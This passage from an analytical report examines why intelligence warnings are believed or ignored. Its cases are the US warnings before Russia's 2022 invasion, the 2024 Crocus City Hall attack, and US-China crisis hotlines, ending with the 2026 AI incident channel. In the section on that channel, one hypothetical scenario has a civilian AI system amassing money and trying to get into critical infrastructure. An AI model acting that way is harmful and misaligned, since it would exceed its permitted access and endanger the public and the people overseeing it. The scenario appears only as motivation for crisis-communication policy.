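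From outside, a government that distrusts the source of a warning can look the same as one that reads the facts differently. In the earlier worked example, a warning from a distrusted source raised a government's estimate of a threat from 20% to only 27%, short of the 40% at which it would act. A government that starts at 5%, because it thinks an invasion would be madness, would reach only 32% even after a warning from a trusted source. The first government might change its mind if it could examine the sources, but the second needs evidence that Putin does not share its view of an invasion. France resembles the second case. German officials seem to have had both problems, more often the belief that an invasion would be madness.

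Some of the predicted dates, such as 16 February, also passed without an attack. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics mockingly compared the American statements to the boy who cried wolf. Marwan's false alarms had hurt his credibility in much the same way.

The sceptics were right that the invasion would bring enormous losses. American analysts wrongly thought Kyiv could fall within days. Putin made the same mistake, and analysts who shared his low opinion of Ukraine's defences may have found it easier to believe he would attack.

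### Zelensky's objection

Burns flew to Kyiv shortly before the war to brief Zelensky. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), he says he told Zelensky that Putin was planning a lightning strike from Belarus to seize Kyiv within days. He also said Russian forces would take the airport at Hostomel, northwest of the city, to bring in airborne troops. They attacked Hostomel on the first day of the war.

Burns thought Zelensky understood the danger and says Ukrainian intelligence also had good information. But Zelensky reportedly told Biden that the Russians would not march on Kyiv, and one of his intelligence advisers said he believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. In late January Zelensky called the build-up psychological pressure. He also asked Biden to tone down the warnings and said publicly that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy.

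Zelensky's public statements are poor evidence of what he believed, because a president trying to prevent panic would say much the same whether or not he expected an attack. He later explained that if the government had spread chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and Russia would have overwhelmed the country. This may be true, but it was also a convenient explanation after the invasion.

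Ukraine's military plans are more informative, and they suggest that it only partly believed the warning. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion because there were too few to surround and capture the city and the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political obstacles. When the invasion began, Russian troops on the northern front outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

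Zelensky and his commanders had their own reports and expected a different kind of war, one more like the fighting they had known since 2014. Distrust of American intelligence does little to explain their response. Heeding the warning openly would also have been expensive. Estimates of the economic damage from the invasion scare exceeded $15 billion, and Ukraine would have borne it even if Russia had never attacked. The publicity that helped Washington persuade its allies therefore made the warning more costly for Kyiv.

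### What German experts were saying

Berlin could also have listened to experts at home. Michaels studied what four academics and four research institutes in Germany said about Russia and Ukraine between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) had worked on Russia and on defence for many years. The other two institutes were founded after Russia's conflict with Ukraine began: the scholarly Centre for East European and International Studies (ZOiS) in 2016, and the Zentrum Liberale Moderne (LibMod), which does more advocacy, in 2017.

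Michaels's searches produced 220 items from the institutes and 105 from the academics. She then removed recordings, items behind paywalls, longer academic publications and anything not directly relevant to the crisis. She counted a text as a warning if it made a claim about future harm, whether or not it recommended a response. She arranged the warnings by date and judged whether they were timely, accurate and convincing. For background, she also interviewed six outside experts, along with the four policymakers.

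She concludes that the great majority of the warnings met all three standards. The experts generally agreed that Russia was able and willing to attack and would not back down unless it got what it demanded. Many urged Berlin to prepare sanctions, halt the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia or give Ukraine military help. Their forecasts of the attack itself varied more.

| Date | Expert | Forecast |
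|---|---|---|
| 16 December | Dumitru Minzarari, SWP | Russia would attack unless it got its demands, but the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion was very small |
| 21 December | Gustav Gressel, LibMod | Russia could invade on a large scale in January or February but was not ready for a long occupation |
| 25 January | Margarete Klein, SWP | An open invasion of the Donbas was the most likely outcome |
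| 15 February | Sarah Pagung, DGAP | Putin might want to take Kyiv and install a new government |
| 18 February | Stefan Meister, DGAP | An attack from the Donbas across the south to Crimea was most likely |
| 21 February | Gwendolyn Sasse, ZOiS | A large-scale attack was increasingly likely, but not before 25 February |

A government that followed this advice would have prepared for a war, though often for a smaller one than Russia launched. By 16 February, Klein had raised her estimate and judged an invasion beyond the Donbas likely and imminent. Although the six experts Michaels interviewed had warned of a full-scale war, five of them still believed, or at least hoped, right up to the invasion that its consequences would deter Moscow.

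The experts were also not fully independent of Washington. Several cited the American disclosures, and some, like the German official, found them hard to trust without knowing the sources.

Michaels does not say what share of the 325 items contained warnings, so her study cannot show how prominent warnings were in the German debate. She left out academics who commented mainly on radio, television or video, including Johannes Varwick, who took a more conciliatory line and had good contacts among policymakers. She says she did not pick experts for their conclusions, and asks whether officials listened mostly to people whose advice was politically convenient.

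Her test of whether a text was convincing is also limited. She looked for credible evidence, a clear judgment of probability and harm, and an explanation of why the matter was important or what to do, but a text can have all of these and still persuade nobody. Experts whom the government sometimes consulted told her that officials had little interest in discussing a large-scale attack.

### Warning as persuasion

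In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) focus on how recipients react to warnings. In their first chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, they ask when warnings of violent conflict abroad lead policymakers to pay more attention, change their attitudes and mobilise to prevent or limit the harm. This standard is easier to meet than preventing a war. None of the American warnings prevented war in 2022, but the one to Britain persuaded ministers and changed what they did.

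A warning can also succeed in part. The theory chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, separates claims about what will happen from claims about why the recipient should care and what they should do. Zelensky already knew why an invasion mattered, but he disputed some of the American predictions and objected to the public alarm.

The book compares the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the Darfur crisis that began in 2003, the Georgian war of 2008 and the Ukrainian conflict of 2014. It examines warnings to the governments of the United States, Britain and Germany, and to the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Meyer and colleagues call warnings from diplomats and intelligence analysts "inside-up", and those from journalists and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) "outside-in".

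King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) says the project began because Meyer kept reading that leaders had ignored excellent early warnings of disasters, most strikingly in Rwanda, and wondered whether the warnings had really been so good. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that earlier research counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most reports on dangerous countries were not framed as warnings. In others, the warning was heavily hedged, unclear or buried in routine news. A researcher who knows that a war followed can easily pick out the sentence that predicted it, but an official at the time had to notice it among many that pointed elsewhere.

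Meyer and colleagues identify six main factors that affect whether a warning persuades people. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the American warnings of 2021 and 2022.

| Factor | In the case of Ukraine |
|---|---|
| How difficult the situation is to diagnose | The troops were visible, but only a few people around Putin knew what he planned |
| How much the recipient has at stake politically | Ukraine's survival was at risk, while Germany also had an important gas trade with Russia to protect |
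| The ability and credibility of the officials who warn | Burns knew Russia well, but his agency had been wrong about Iraq |
| Whether a few able and credible outsiders join in | German experts warned repeatedly, to little official interest |
| Competition from other business | A new German coalition took office on 8 December, during the build-up |
| Existing policy biases | Berlin was committed to seeking a diplomatic solution |

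Two of the six factors concern the messenger. An official's influence depends on individual ability and credibility. Among journalists and NGOs, a small group of highly capable and credible people has the most influence, so the number of people warning matters less than who they are. Officials' warnings also reflect what the media and NGOs are reporting. In 2021 information also moved in the other direction, when the Washington Post published American intelligence and German experts then cited it. A minister who heard the same warning from his analysts, his newspaper and a think tank may therefore have been hearing information that came from a single source.

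The caution about hindsight applies only partly to Ukraine. The American warnings were explicit, public and frequent, so people could recognise them without knowing the outcome. The caution applies more to the German experts. Michaels used texts written at the time, so her evidence doesn't depend on the experts' memories, which could be faulty, but she chose which passages to report after the invasion had proved them right.

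### The nuclear warnings of autumn 2022

In April 2022, Burns said there was no practical evidence, such as deployments, behind the Kremlin's nuclear rhetoric, CBS News reported. American officials were more worried by the autumn. In September, as Ukrainian forces were recapturing territory, Putin said that Russia would use every means it had to defend itself and that he was not bluffing. On 25 September, Sullivan said publicly that any nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and that the United States had explained in private exactly what it meant. Those messages remain secret. Kurizaki's theory would suggest that keeping the details private made it easier for Putin to comply without appearing to give in.

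On 14 November Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara. Burns told CBS News that Biden had asked him to make clear to Naryshkin, and through him to Putin, the serious consequences of using any nuclear weapon. He was not there to negotiate over the war. Burns thought both Naryshkin and Putin understood the warning, although he found Naryshkin defiant and overconfident.

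Naryshkin was a senior messenger but perhaps not a reliable one. In February Putin had humiliated him on television when he hesitated over recognising the breakaway regions of the Donbas. Burns says that the people around Putin tended to tell Putin what he wanted to hear, so Naryshkin had reason to soften an American threat. Softening it would have been less dangerous because Putin could also learn the American position from the earlier private messages and Sullivan's public statement.

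Russia did not use a nuclear weapon that autumn, but this is weak evidence that the warnings worked. Suppose the chance that Putin would use one was 10% if the warnings had no effect and 5% if they did. The chance that he would hold back was then 90% in the first case and 95% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now think it only 51% likely that the warnings had an effect.

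The Ankara meeting probably came too late to be decisive. Russian troops had left the city of Kherson by 11 November, and some American officials had feared that a defeat there might drive Putin to use a nuclear weapon. If he was considering it, the earlier messages were more likely to have influenced him.

Burns also valued the opposition to nuclear use expressed by China's leaders and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Both countries had much better relations with Moscow than Washington did, so Putin could not easily dismiss their objections as hostile propaganda. They were also speaking for themselves, not relaying an American message, and Russia relied on its trade with them. Putin could therefore learn something from them about the consequences of using a nuclear weapon that he could not learn from Burns.

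Burns had also carried Biden's threats to Putin in 2021, without success, but he was then asking Putin to give up on controlling Ukraine, which Putin thought essential. In 2022 he was asking Putin not to use nuclear weapons, which Putin may never have intended to do.

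## Moscow, 2024: a terrorism warning from an adversary

In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that the Islamic State was about to attack people in Moscow. The two governments were hostile because the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence that helped it hit Russian forces. But this warning was an alert, in which the United States asked Putin only to protect his own citizens. On 19 March he publicly called such warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later four gunmen entered Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, shot at people waiting for a rock band and set the building on fire. They killed 149 people and wounded more than 600, according to CBS News' *19 convicted over Moscow concert hall attack claimed by ISIS* (2026).

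The Islamic State claimed the attack, and American officials blamed its Afghan branch, ISIS-K. The Insider's *U.S. sentences militant who instructed terrorists in Moscow’s 2024 Crocus City Hall* (2026) reports that an American court has since sentenced an Afghan, Mohammad Sharifullah, to 20 years in prison. The US Justice Department says he worked for ISIS-K and told the gunmen how to use their weapons.

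### The duty to warn

American agencies were following a standing rule when they warned Moscow. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a directive signed in July 2015, requires an agency with "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victims or the people responsible for protecting them. The rule covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to buildings as well as to individuals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) traces the principle back several decades.

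An agency can waive the duty to warn if, for example, the intended victim already knows of the threat or is a terrorist, or if a warning would unduly endanger American sources. One senior officer confirms that the information meets the threshold for a warning, and a different one decides on any waiver. If it is unclear whether the information meets the threshold and no waiver applies, the agency should warn. The warning must contain nothing that identifies the source.

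In principle, the rule makes a warning easier to believe, because an agency that has to report every serious threat is not picking this one for political effect. But a foreign government cannot check that the Americans apply the rule evenly. Warning in doubtful cases also produces more false alarms, and a recipient who knows nothing about the source cannot easily tell which warnings are doubtful.

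### What Washington told Moscow

On 6 March, the CIA's station in Moscow privately warned Russian officials of a plot by ISIS-K, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The American embassy published a notice the next day because the plot might also endanger Americans. The notice said extremists had "imminent plans" to attack concerts and other big events in Moscow, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. It did not name a group or a venue.

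At first, commentators could assess only the public warning, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Moscow Attack Shows Troubling Lethal Reach of ISIS* judged too vague to act on. On 2 April, The Washington Post reported that the private warning had named Crocus City Hall as a potential target. Its sources were unnamed American officials, who had an obvious interest in showing that the warning had been good. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* gave the same account but added that the warning had been imprecise about the timing of the attack.

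Aleksandr Bortnikov, the director of Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, said the information was "of a general nature". Naryshkin, the foreign intelligence chief, said it was too general to identify the attackers fully. The Russian and American accounts may both be true, since the Americans could have named the building without naming the attackers. The Americans also shared no more than they had to, because they feared the Russians would discover their sources. This distrust probably made the warning less useful.

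Naming the venue put American sources at some risk, but it could not show that the warning was genuine, because someone who invented a plot could also name a venue and would have no source to lose.

### What the Russian services did

The FSB seems to have acted at first. On 7 March it announced that it had killed two Kazakhs while disrupting an ISIS-K plot against a Moscow synagogue. One American official told the Post that the private warning had mentioned plans to attack a synagogue. If the warning led to the raid, the FSB acted on part of it within a day, but that speed might also mean the FSB was already watching the men.

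Security at Crocus City Hall also increased in early March. Guards searched bags and used dogs, and staff learned what to do in an attack. Employees later remembered seeing one of the gunmen, Shamsidin Fariduni, at the hall on 7 March. He may have noticed the guards and decided to wait, or the Americans may have had the date wrong.

American officials think the Russians may have relaxed once the 48 hours had passed. A deadline can make the recipient relax too soon, because extra guards may make plotters wait. Suppose the FSB thought there was a 60% chance that the plot was real, and an 80% chance that real plotters would strike within the 48 hours. After two quiet days, it should lower its estimate that the plot was real to 23%. But if extra guards would delay half of the plotters who would otherwise have struck in that time, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

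Putin's speech to senior FSB officers on 19 March is not reliable evidence of what he believed, because he was also using it to attack the West. Interfax's *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations* reports that he told the officers to "seriously strengthen anti-terrorist work in all directions". But his example of terrorist methods was the bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipeline, and he said the FSB's most important work was in Ukraine. An officer who took the speech as guidance would have had little reason to keep looking for ISIS-K.

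Russian officials had other evidence of the danger, so distrust of Washington is only part of the explanation. The Fiji Times reported that on 2 March FSB forces in southern Russia killed six gunmen whom they identified as members of the Islamic State. The Dossier Center, a research group founded by the exiled Russian tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky, obtained what it said were internal intelligence reports that had reached Russia's Security Council. The reports, which The New York Times could not verify, warned that ISIS-K might use radicalised Tajiks to attack Russia, and the four gunmen who carried out the Moscow attack were all Tajik citizens. But the reports did not mention the American warning or an attack in Moscow.

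Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on the Russian services, argues that the FSB was concentrating on dissent and Ukrainian sabotage because those worried the Kremlin most. American and European officials told the Times, however, that the unit tracking Islamists still had plenty of staff and money. The police response was also poor, and even complete trust in the CIA would not have fixed that. Russian media reported that specialised units took more than an hour to reach the hall and then waited more than 30 minutes before going in.

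### St Petersburg and Kerman

Russia had welcomed American warnings before. In December 2017 the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State plot to kill people at famous sights in St Petersburg, and credited American information. Putin thanked President Trump, and within weeks the heads of Russia's three main intelligence agencies travelled to Washington, according to RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking*. Putin thanked the Americans again in 2019, after a second tip about St Petersburg.

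The table compares these warnings with two other 2024 warnings about the Islamic State. The account of the Turkish warning comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Turkish intelligence warned of second Moscow terror attack after Crocus City Hall* (2024), which relies on a Turkish newspaper.

| Warning | What the recipient reportedly learned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Russia, 2017 and 2019 | Enough to help the FSB stop the plots | No attack, and Putin thanked Washington |
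| United States to Iran, before the Kerman bombing of January 2024 | Details that American officials thought might have helped Iran stop it | Two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people |
| United States to Russia, March 2024 | The group and a possible venue, with imprecise timing | The FSB raided a synagogue plot, but the Crocus attack went ahead |
| Turkey to Russia, after Crocus | A plan to attack a crowded Moscow shopping centre, but not which one or when | Russia reportedly prevented the attack |

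The three American tips to Russia all passed between intelligence agencies. Relations were much worse by the third, so lost trust may help explain the different result, but the tips also differed in content. A tip that leads police to the plotters is far easier to use than one that only names a building.

Relations were also poor in 2017, a year after Washington expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. Douglas London, a retired CIA officer who took part in the 2017 exchange, told RFE/RL that judging the relationship by that success was misleading because daily cooperation "was never good". Russia used the information anyway. If the CIA's warning also led to the synagogue raid, Russia was still using American tips in 2024. The comparison with 2017 is therefore better evidence that Putin had stopped publicly thanking the Americans than that his officers had stopped listening.

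The Kerman case adds little evidence, because Iran never acknowledged the warning and its officials may have tried to act on it. The warning became public only because American officials disclosed it after the bombing. If an American tip had helped Iran prevent an attack, Iran would have had good reason to keep it secret. Known warnings to hostile governments therefore probably overrepresent failures.

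The Turkish warning was the vaguest, but it reportedly worked. Russia was on better terms with Turkey, which had not joined the Western sanctions. After the Crocus City Hall attack, however, Russian officials would have taken almost any warning of another attack seriously.

A specific warning can fail even when the recipient investigates it. In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and the CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Chechen immigrant in the United States, had embraced radical Islamism. The FBI looked into him for three months and found no links to terrorism. In 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A US government review found that the agencies had made mistakes in handling the tip and that the FSB had not answered a request for more information.

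### How a public warning can backfire

The embassy published its notice about a week before Russia's presidential election, when the Kremlin badly wanted a high turnout. Galeotti believes the Americans acted in good faith but that Putin thought they were trying to frighten voters. The private message gave less cause for this suspicion because voters would not see it.

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, offer a model of how a statement can have the opposite of its intended effect. The listener starts with a belief *p* that the claim is true. He also remembers the source being right *a* times and wrong *b* times. After hearing the claim, he believes it with probability

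*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

A recipient's belief in a warning rises if he thinks the source is usually right and falls if he thinks it is usually wrong. The examples below apply the formula to a terrorism warning.

| Belief before the warning | Source right 80% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 86% | 60% | 39% |

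The distrusted source in the report's first worked example still raised belief in the threat slightly, because it warned more often when the threat was real. A warning reduces belief only if the listener thinks the source warns more often when there is no threat. A Russian official who thought the United States wanted to harm his country might expect it to keep quiet about real plots and invent false ones.

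In the model, the listener also revises his opinion of the source. Suppose he remembers it being right three times in ten. If it makes a claim he considers 20% likely, his estimate of its accuracy falls from 30% to 28%. If he considers the claim 80% likely, the estimate rises to 33%. A source that keeps giving unwelcome warnings can therefore lose trust before anyone knows whether the warnings are true.

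Chaudoin and Lim tested the model in October 2024 on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC). All then rated on a 100-point scale how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

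The American accusation lowered this rating overall. It fell most, by 4.4 points, among people who already thought Russia guilty but trusted the United States less than most people in their country did. It fell by 3.2 points among those who doubted both Russia's guilt and the United States. The ICC's accusation had almost no overall effect because it raised the rating by about 3 points in one group and lowered it by about 3 in another, as the model predicts. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points after its accusation, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 after its own.

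Some results don't fit the model. The American accusation failed to persuade even people who had doubted Russia's guilt but had above-average trust in the United States, the group whose views the model predicts will change most. This may be partly because above-average trust could still be low, since Turkish respondents rated the United States only 36 out of 100 for trustworthiness on average. The effects were also small, and the respondents were judging an accusation against someone else, not a danger to themselves. The experiment makes it plausible that the embassy's notice hardened Russian disbelief, but it cannot show that it did, especially among officers who also had the private message.

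The attack proved the Americans right about the danger but did not restore trust in them. Bortnikov named the United States among those to blame, and Russian officials presented the warning as possible evidence of American complicity. Chaudoin and Lim's model does not allow for this reaction, because it measures only how often a source is right. A hostile listener can accept that the Americans knew about the plot and conclude that they knew because they were involved. In March 2026, a Moscow court convicted 19 people after a closed trial. TASS's *Russian court hands sentences to Crocus City Hall attackers, accomplices* reported that investigators still said the attack had served the interests of Ukraine's leaders.

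## The United States and China: crisis lines from 1998 to the AI channel of 2026

The United States and China have set up several crisis lines since 1998, and in September 2026 they agreed to add a channel for incidents involving AI. These are all official channels, so a Chinese general who hears from the American defence secretary over one of them has no reason to wonder whether the caller speaks for the American government, as American officials had to wonder about Feklisov and the Soviet government in 1962. But American officials who have tried to reach Beijing in a crisis have often found that nobody would take the call. By contrast, the United States was able to deliver its terrorism warning to Moscow in March 2024 even though relations were very bad.

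### The links and when Beijing agreed to them

In April 1998, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. American defence officials then spent years asking for a line to the Chinese military, and Beijing agreed to one in February 2008. The two sides added video to the defence link in 2015. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace these links and several smaller agreements, and find that China has often negotiated them after a quarrel.

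| Year | What the two governments set up | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The presidential telephone link | A confrontation over Taiwan in 1996 |
| 2008 | The defence telephone link | In 2007 China tested an anti-satellite missile and refused to let American warships shelter from a storm in Hong Kong |
| 2014 | Memoranda on giving notice of major military activities and on behaviour at sea and in the air | Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties |
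| 2020 | A working group on crisis communications | Disputes over COVID-19, the expulsion of American journalists and the closure of China's consulate in Houston |

Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values these negotiations mainly as a way to repair relations. If so, its agreement to a new line is poor evidence that it will answer calls.

### Unanswered calls

In 1999, a year after the link between the two presidents was set up, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. For several days, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take President Bill Clinton's call, and China suspended military contacts. In 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter. The Chinese foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher.

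In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. China refused contact most plainly in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed into American airspace. Austin tried the defence telephone link, which the Americans had thought existed for exactly this kind of event, but the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, would not speak to him. The Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

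Not all of these episodes tested a crisis line. Prueher was making an ordinary diplomatic call, seven years before the defence link existed. In 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, the crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back and then ignored them, but nobody seems to have tried the defence link. The refusals by Jiang and Wei are the best evidence that an official line does not by itself ensure that the other side will listen.

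The public record may make the lines look worse than they are. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know how past crises would have gone without the hotlines. American officials also have a reason to tell reporters when their calls go unanswered, whereas a call that clears up a misunderstanding may stay secret.

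### Milley's call in 2020

The best-known success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officers feared that President Donald Trump might attack China to create a crisis before the American election. Participants in Track 2 meetings passed this concern to the American defence establishment. Milley then spoke to his Chinese counterpart over the defence link and, Ruhl reports, told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

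In the Track 2 meetings, Chinese participants could describe Beijing's fears to retired American officers without committing their government to anything. Without such hints, Milley might not have known that he needed to call. Over the defence link, he could give an assurance on behalf of the American armed forces, which a retired officer could not have done, although he was a military adviser and the decision to attack would not have been his.

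His promise was cheap talk in the sense that a government planning a surprise attack would have said the same thing. It is also hard to tell how much it reassured Beijing, because no attack was coming and the election soon passed. It is clearer why the Chinese wanted to hear from him. Freeman and McFarland contrast the call with the balloon incident of 2023, when China did not fear imminent American military action. In 2020 it thought such action might be imminent, so a statement of American intentions was valuable.

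Milley held the same post in 2020 and 2022 but got through only the first time, so his rank cannot explain the difference. Relations had changed by 2022, but what the Chinese stood to gain from talking had changed more obviously. They were anxious for reassurance in 2020, whereas in 2022 they were trying to make Washington regret Pelosi's visit.

### Why Beijing does not answer

Freeman and McFarland took their title from a Chinese objection to crisis lines. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. It believes a reliable crisis line would encourage more of these operations by making them less dangerous, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. A government that reasons this way has a motive to keep the line unreliable.

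Chinese officials may also be unable to speak. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows down, and few people below the top have the authority to decide anything in real time. An official who talks to a foreign government on his own initiative risks being accused of being under foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and agreed on a response, which can take days.

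Beijing can benefit from refusing a call during a crisis, because silence can show anger and keep Washington uncertain. A quick, friendly conversation would lose that advantage. Chinese strategists describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and the armed forces have developed a doctrine of "effective control" that allows deliberate escalation.

Two Chinese scholars stress the difference from the Cold War. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing considers building up its retaliatory forces and keeping them secret more important than reassurance. Chinese leaders also tend to see crisis lines as a distraction from what they regard as the real cause of instability, Washington's refusal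 to accept their political system and "core interests".

These explanations predict different behaviour. Officials who are waiting for instructions should answer late, as the foreign ministry did in 2001. Leaders who want to punish Washington or keep it worried should refuse even after they have made up their minds, which fits 2023, when the defence ministry gave a political reason for its refusal. Either explanation could account for Jiang's silence in 1999. As China's top leader, he needed nobody's permission to pick up the telephone, but he may have wanted to settle a position with his colleagues first. The seat-belt argument fits the 2001 collision well but the embassy bombing badly, since the bombing had nothing to do with American patrols near China.

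Better procedures for the lines could shorten a delay, but they would do little about a deliberate refusal by leaders.

### How to read silence

An unanswered call is dangerous if the two sides attach different meanings to it. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10% chance that China is preparing to use force, and that China would ignore 90% of calls if it were. The table shows what his estimate should be after nobody answers.

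| How often he thinks the Chinese ignore calls when they are not preparing to use force | His belief after an unanswered call |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 11% |

Silence would badly frighten an official in the first row, perhaps without cause. Freeman and McFarland suggest that experience with the Soviet hotline led Americans to expect swift replies to urgent messages, which would put them closer to the first row than they should be. They advise Washington to stop relying on the lines to contain a crisis. Following that advice would also make silence less alarming, but an official in the second row learns almost nothing from silence, even when China really is preparing to fight.

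### The case for keeping the lines

Freeman and McFarland still want Washington to maintain the lines. They recall that in 1950 Washington never asked Beijing whether to take the indirect warnings about Korea seriously. The existing links also help with routine military contacts and with repairing relations after a crisis. But Freeman and McFarland would add channels that Beijing has less reason to suspend. They suggest a series of low-profile meetings between designated officials, like the ambassadors' talks of the 1950s and 1960s. They also suggest a non-partisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when the president changed and whom Chinese officials could get to know.

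They also want more support for Track 2. Both had a personal interest in the argument because they worked at the US Institute of Peace, a body funded by Congress that supported such exchanges until it closed. The events of 2020 nevertheless support their argument.

Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's proposal for a crisis line that carries only text. A text link is easier to protect from wartime damage, and nobody has to improvise an answer while a foreign official waits. It could also let the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. Freeman and McFarland think a fairly junior Chinese official could do this without committing his government. In 1965, William Bundy sent Chen Yi an acknowledgement of this kind through the British.

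An acknowledgement would help most when the Chinese are slow to reply because they are still deciding. Washington would know its message had arrived and could give them time. But if China's leaders wanted the Americans to worry, they could also forbid acknowledgements.

Contacts have been good recently. At the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But Beijing has usually been willing to discuss crises in calm periods, so these meetings are little evidence of what it would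 do after another collision.

### The AI incident channel

Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI in June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the technology. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington urgently needs to tell the Chinese military that whatever the weapon does next is unintended. In another, China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country is amassing money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together.

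He thought the two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. His model was the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, under which Washington and Moscow used their hotline to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. A similar agreement on AI might also require notice of large training runs or new military systems that use AI.

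Official talks began moving in that direction two years later. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way for the two governments to notify each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

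President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
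| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for an especially powerful kind. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is harmless, but within a day of the summit the two governments were describing one of its results differently.

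The texts describe the channel in almost the same words, mainly because they give so little detail. Berkowitz noted that the kinds of incident and the kinds of notice were both unclear. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that a week later Bessent still spoke of a notification process he planned to propose, and thought Beijing would accept it. The leaders had therefore agreed to have a channel before their officials had worked out what it was.

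On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that they expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, said the mechanism was not yet working. Until then, the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

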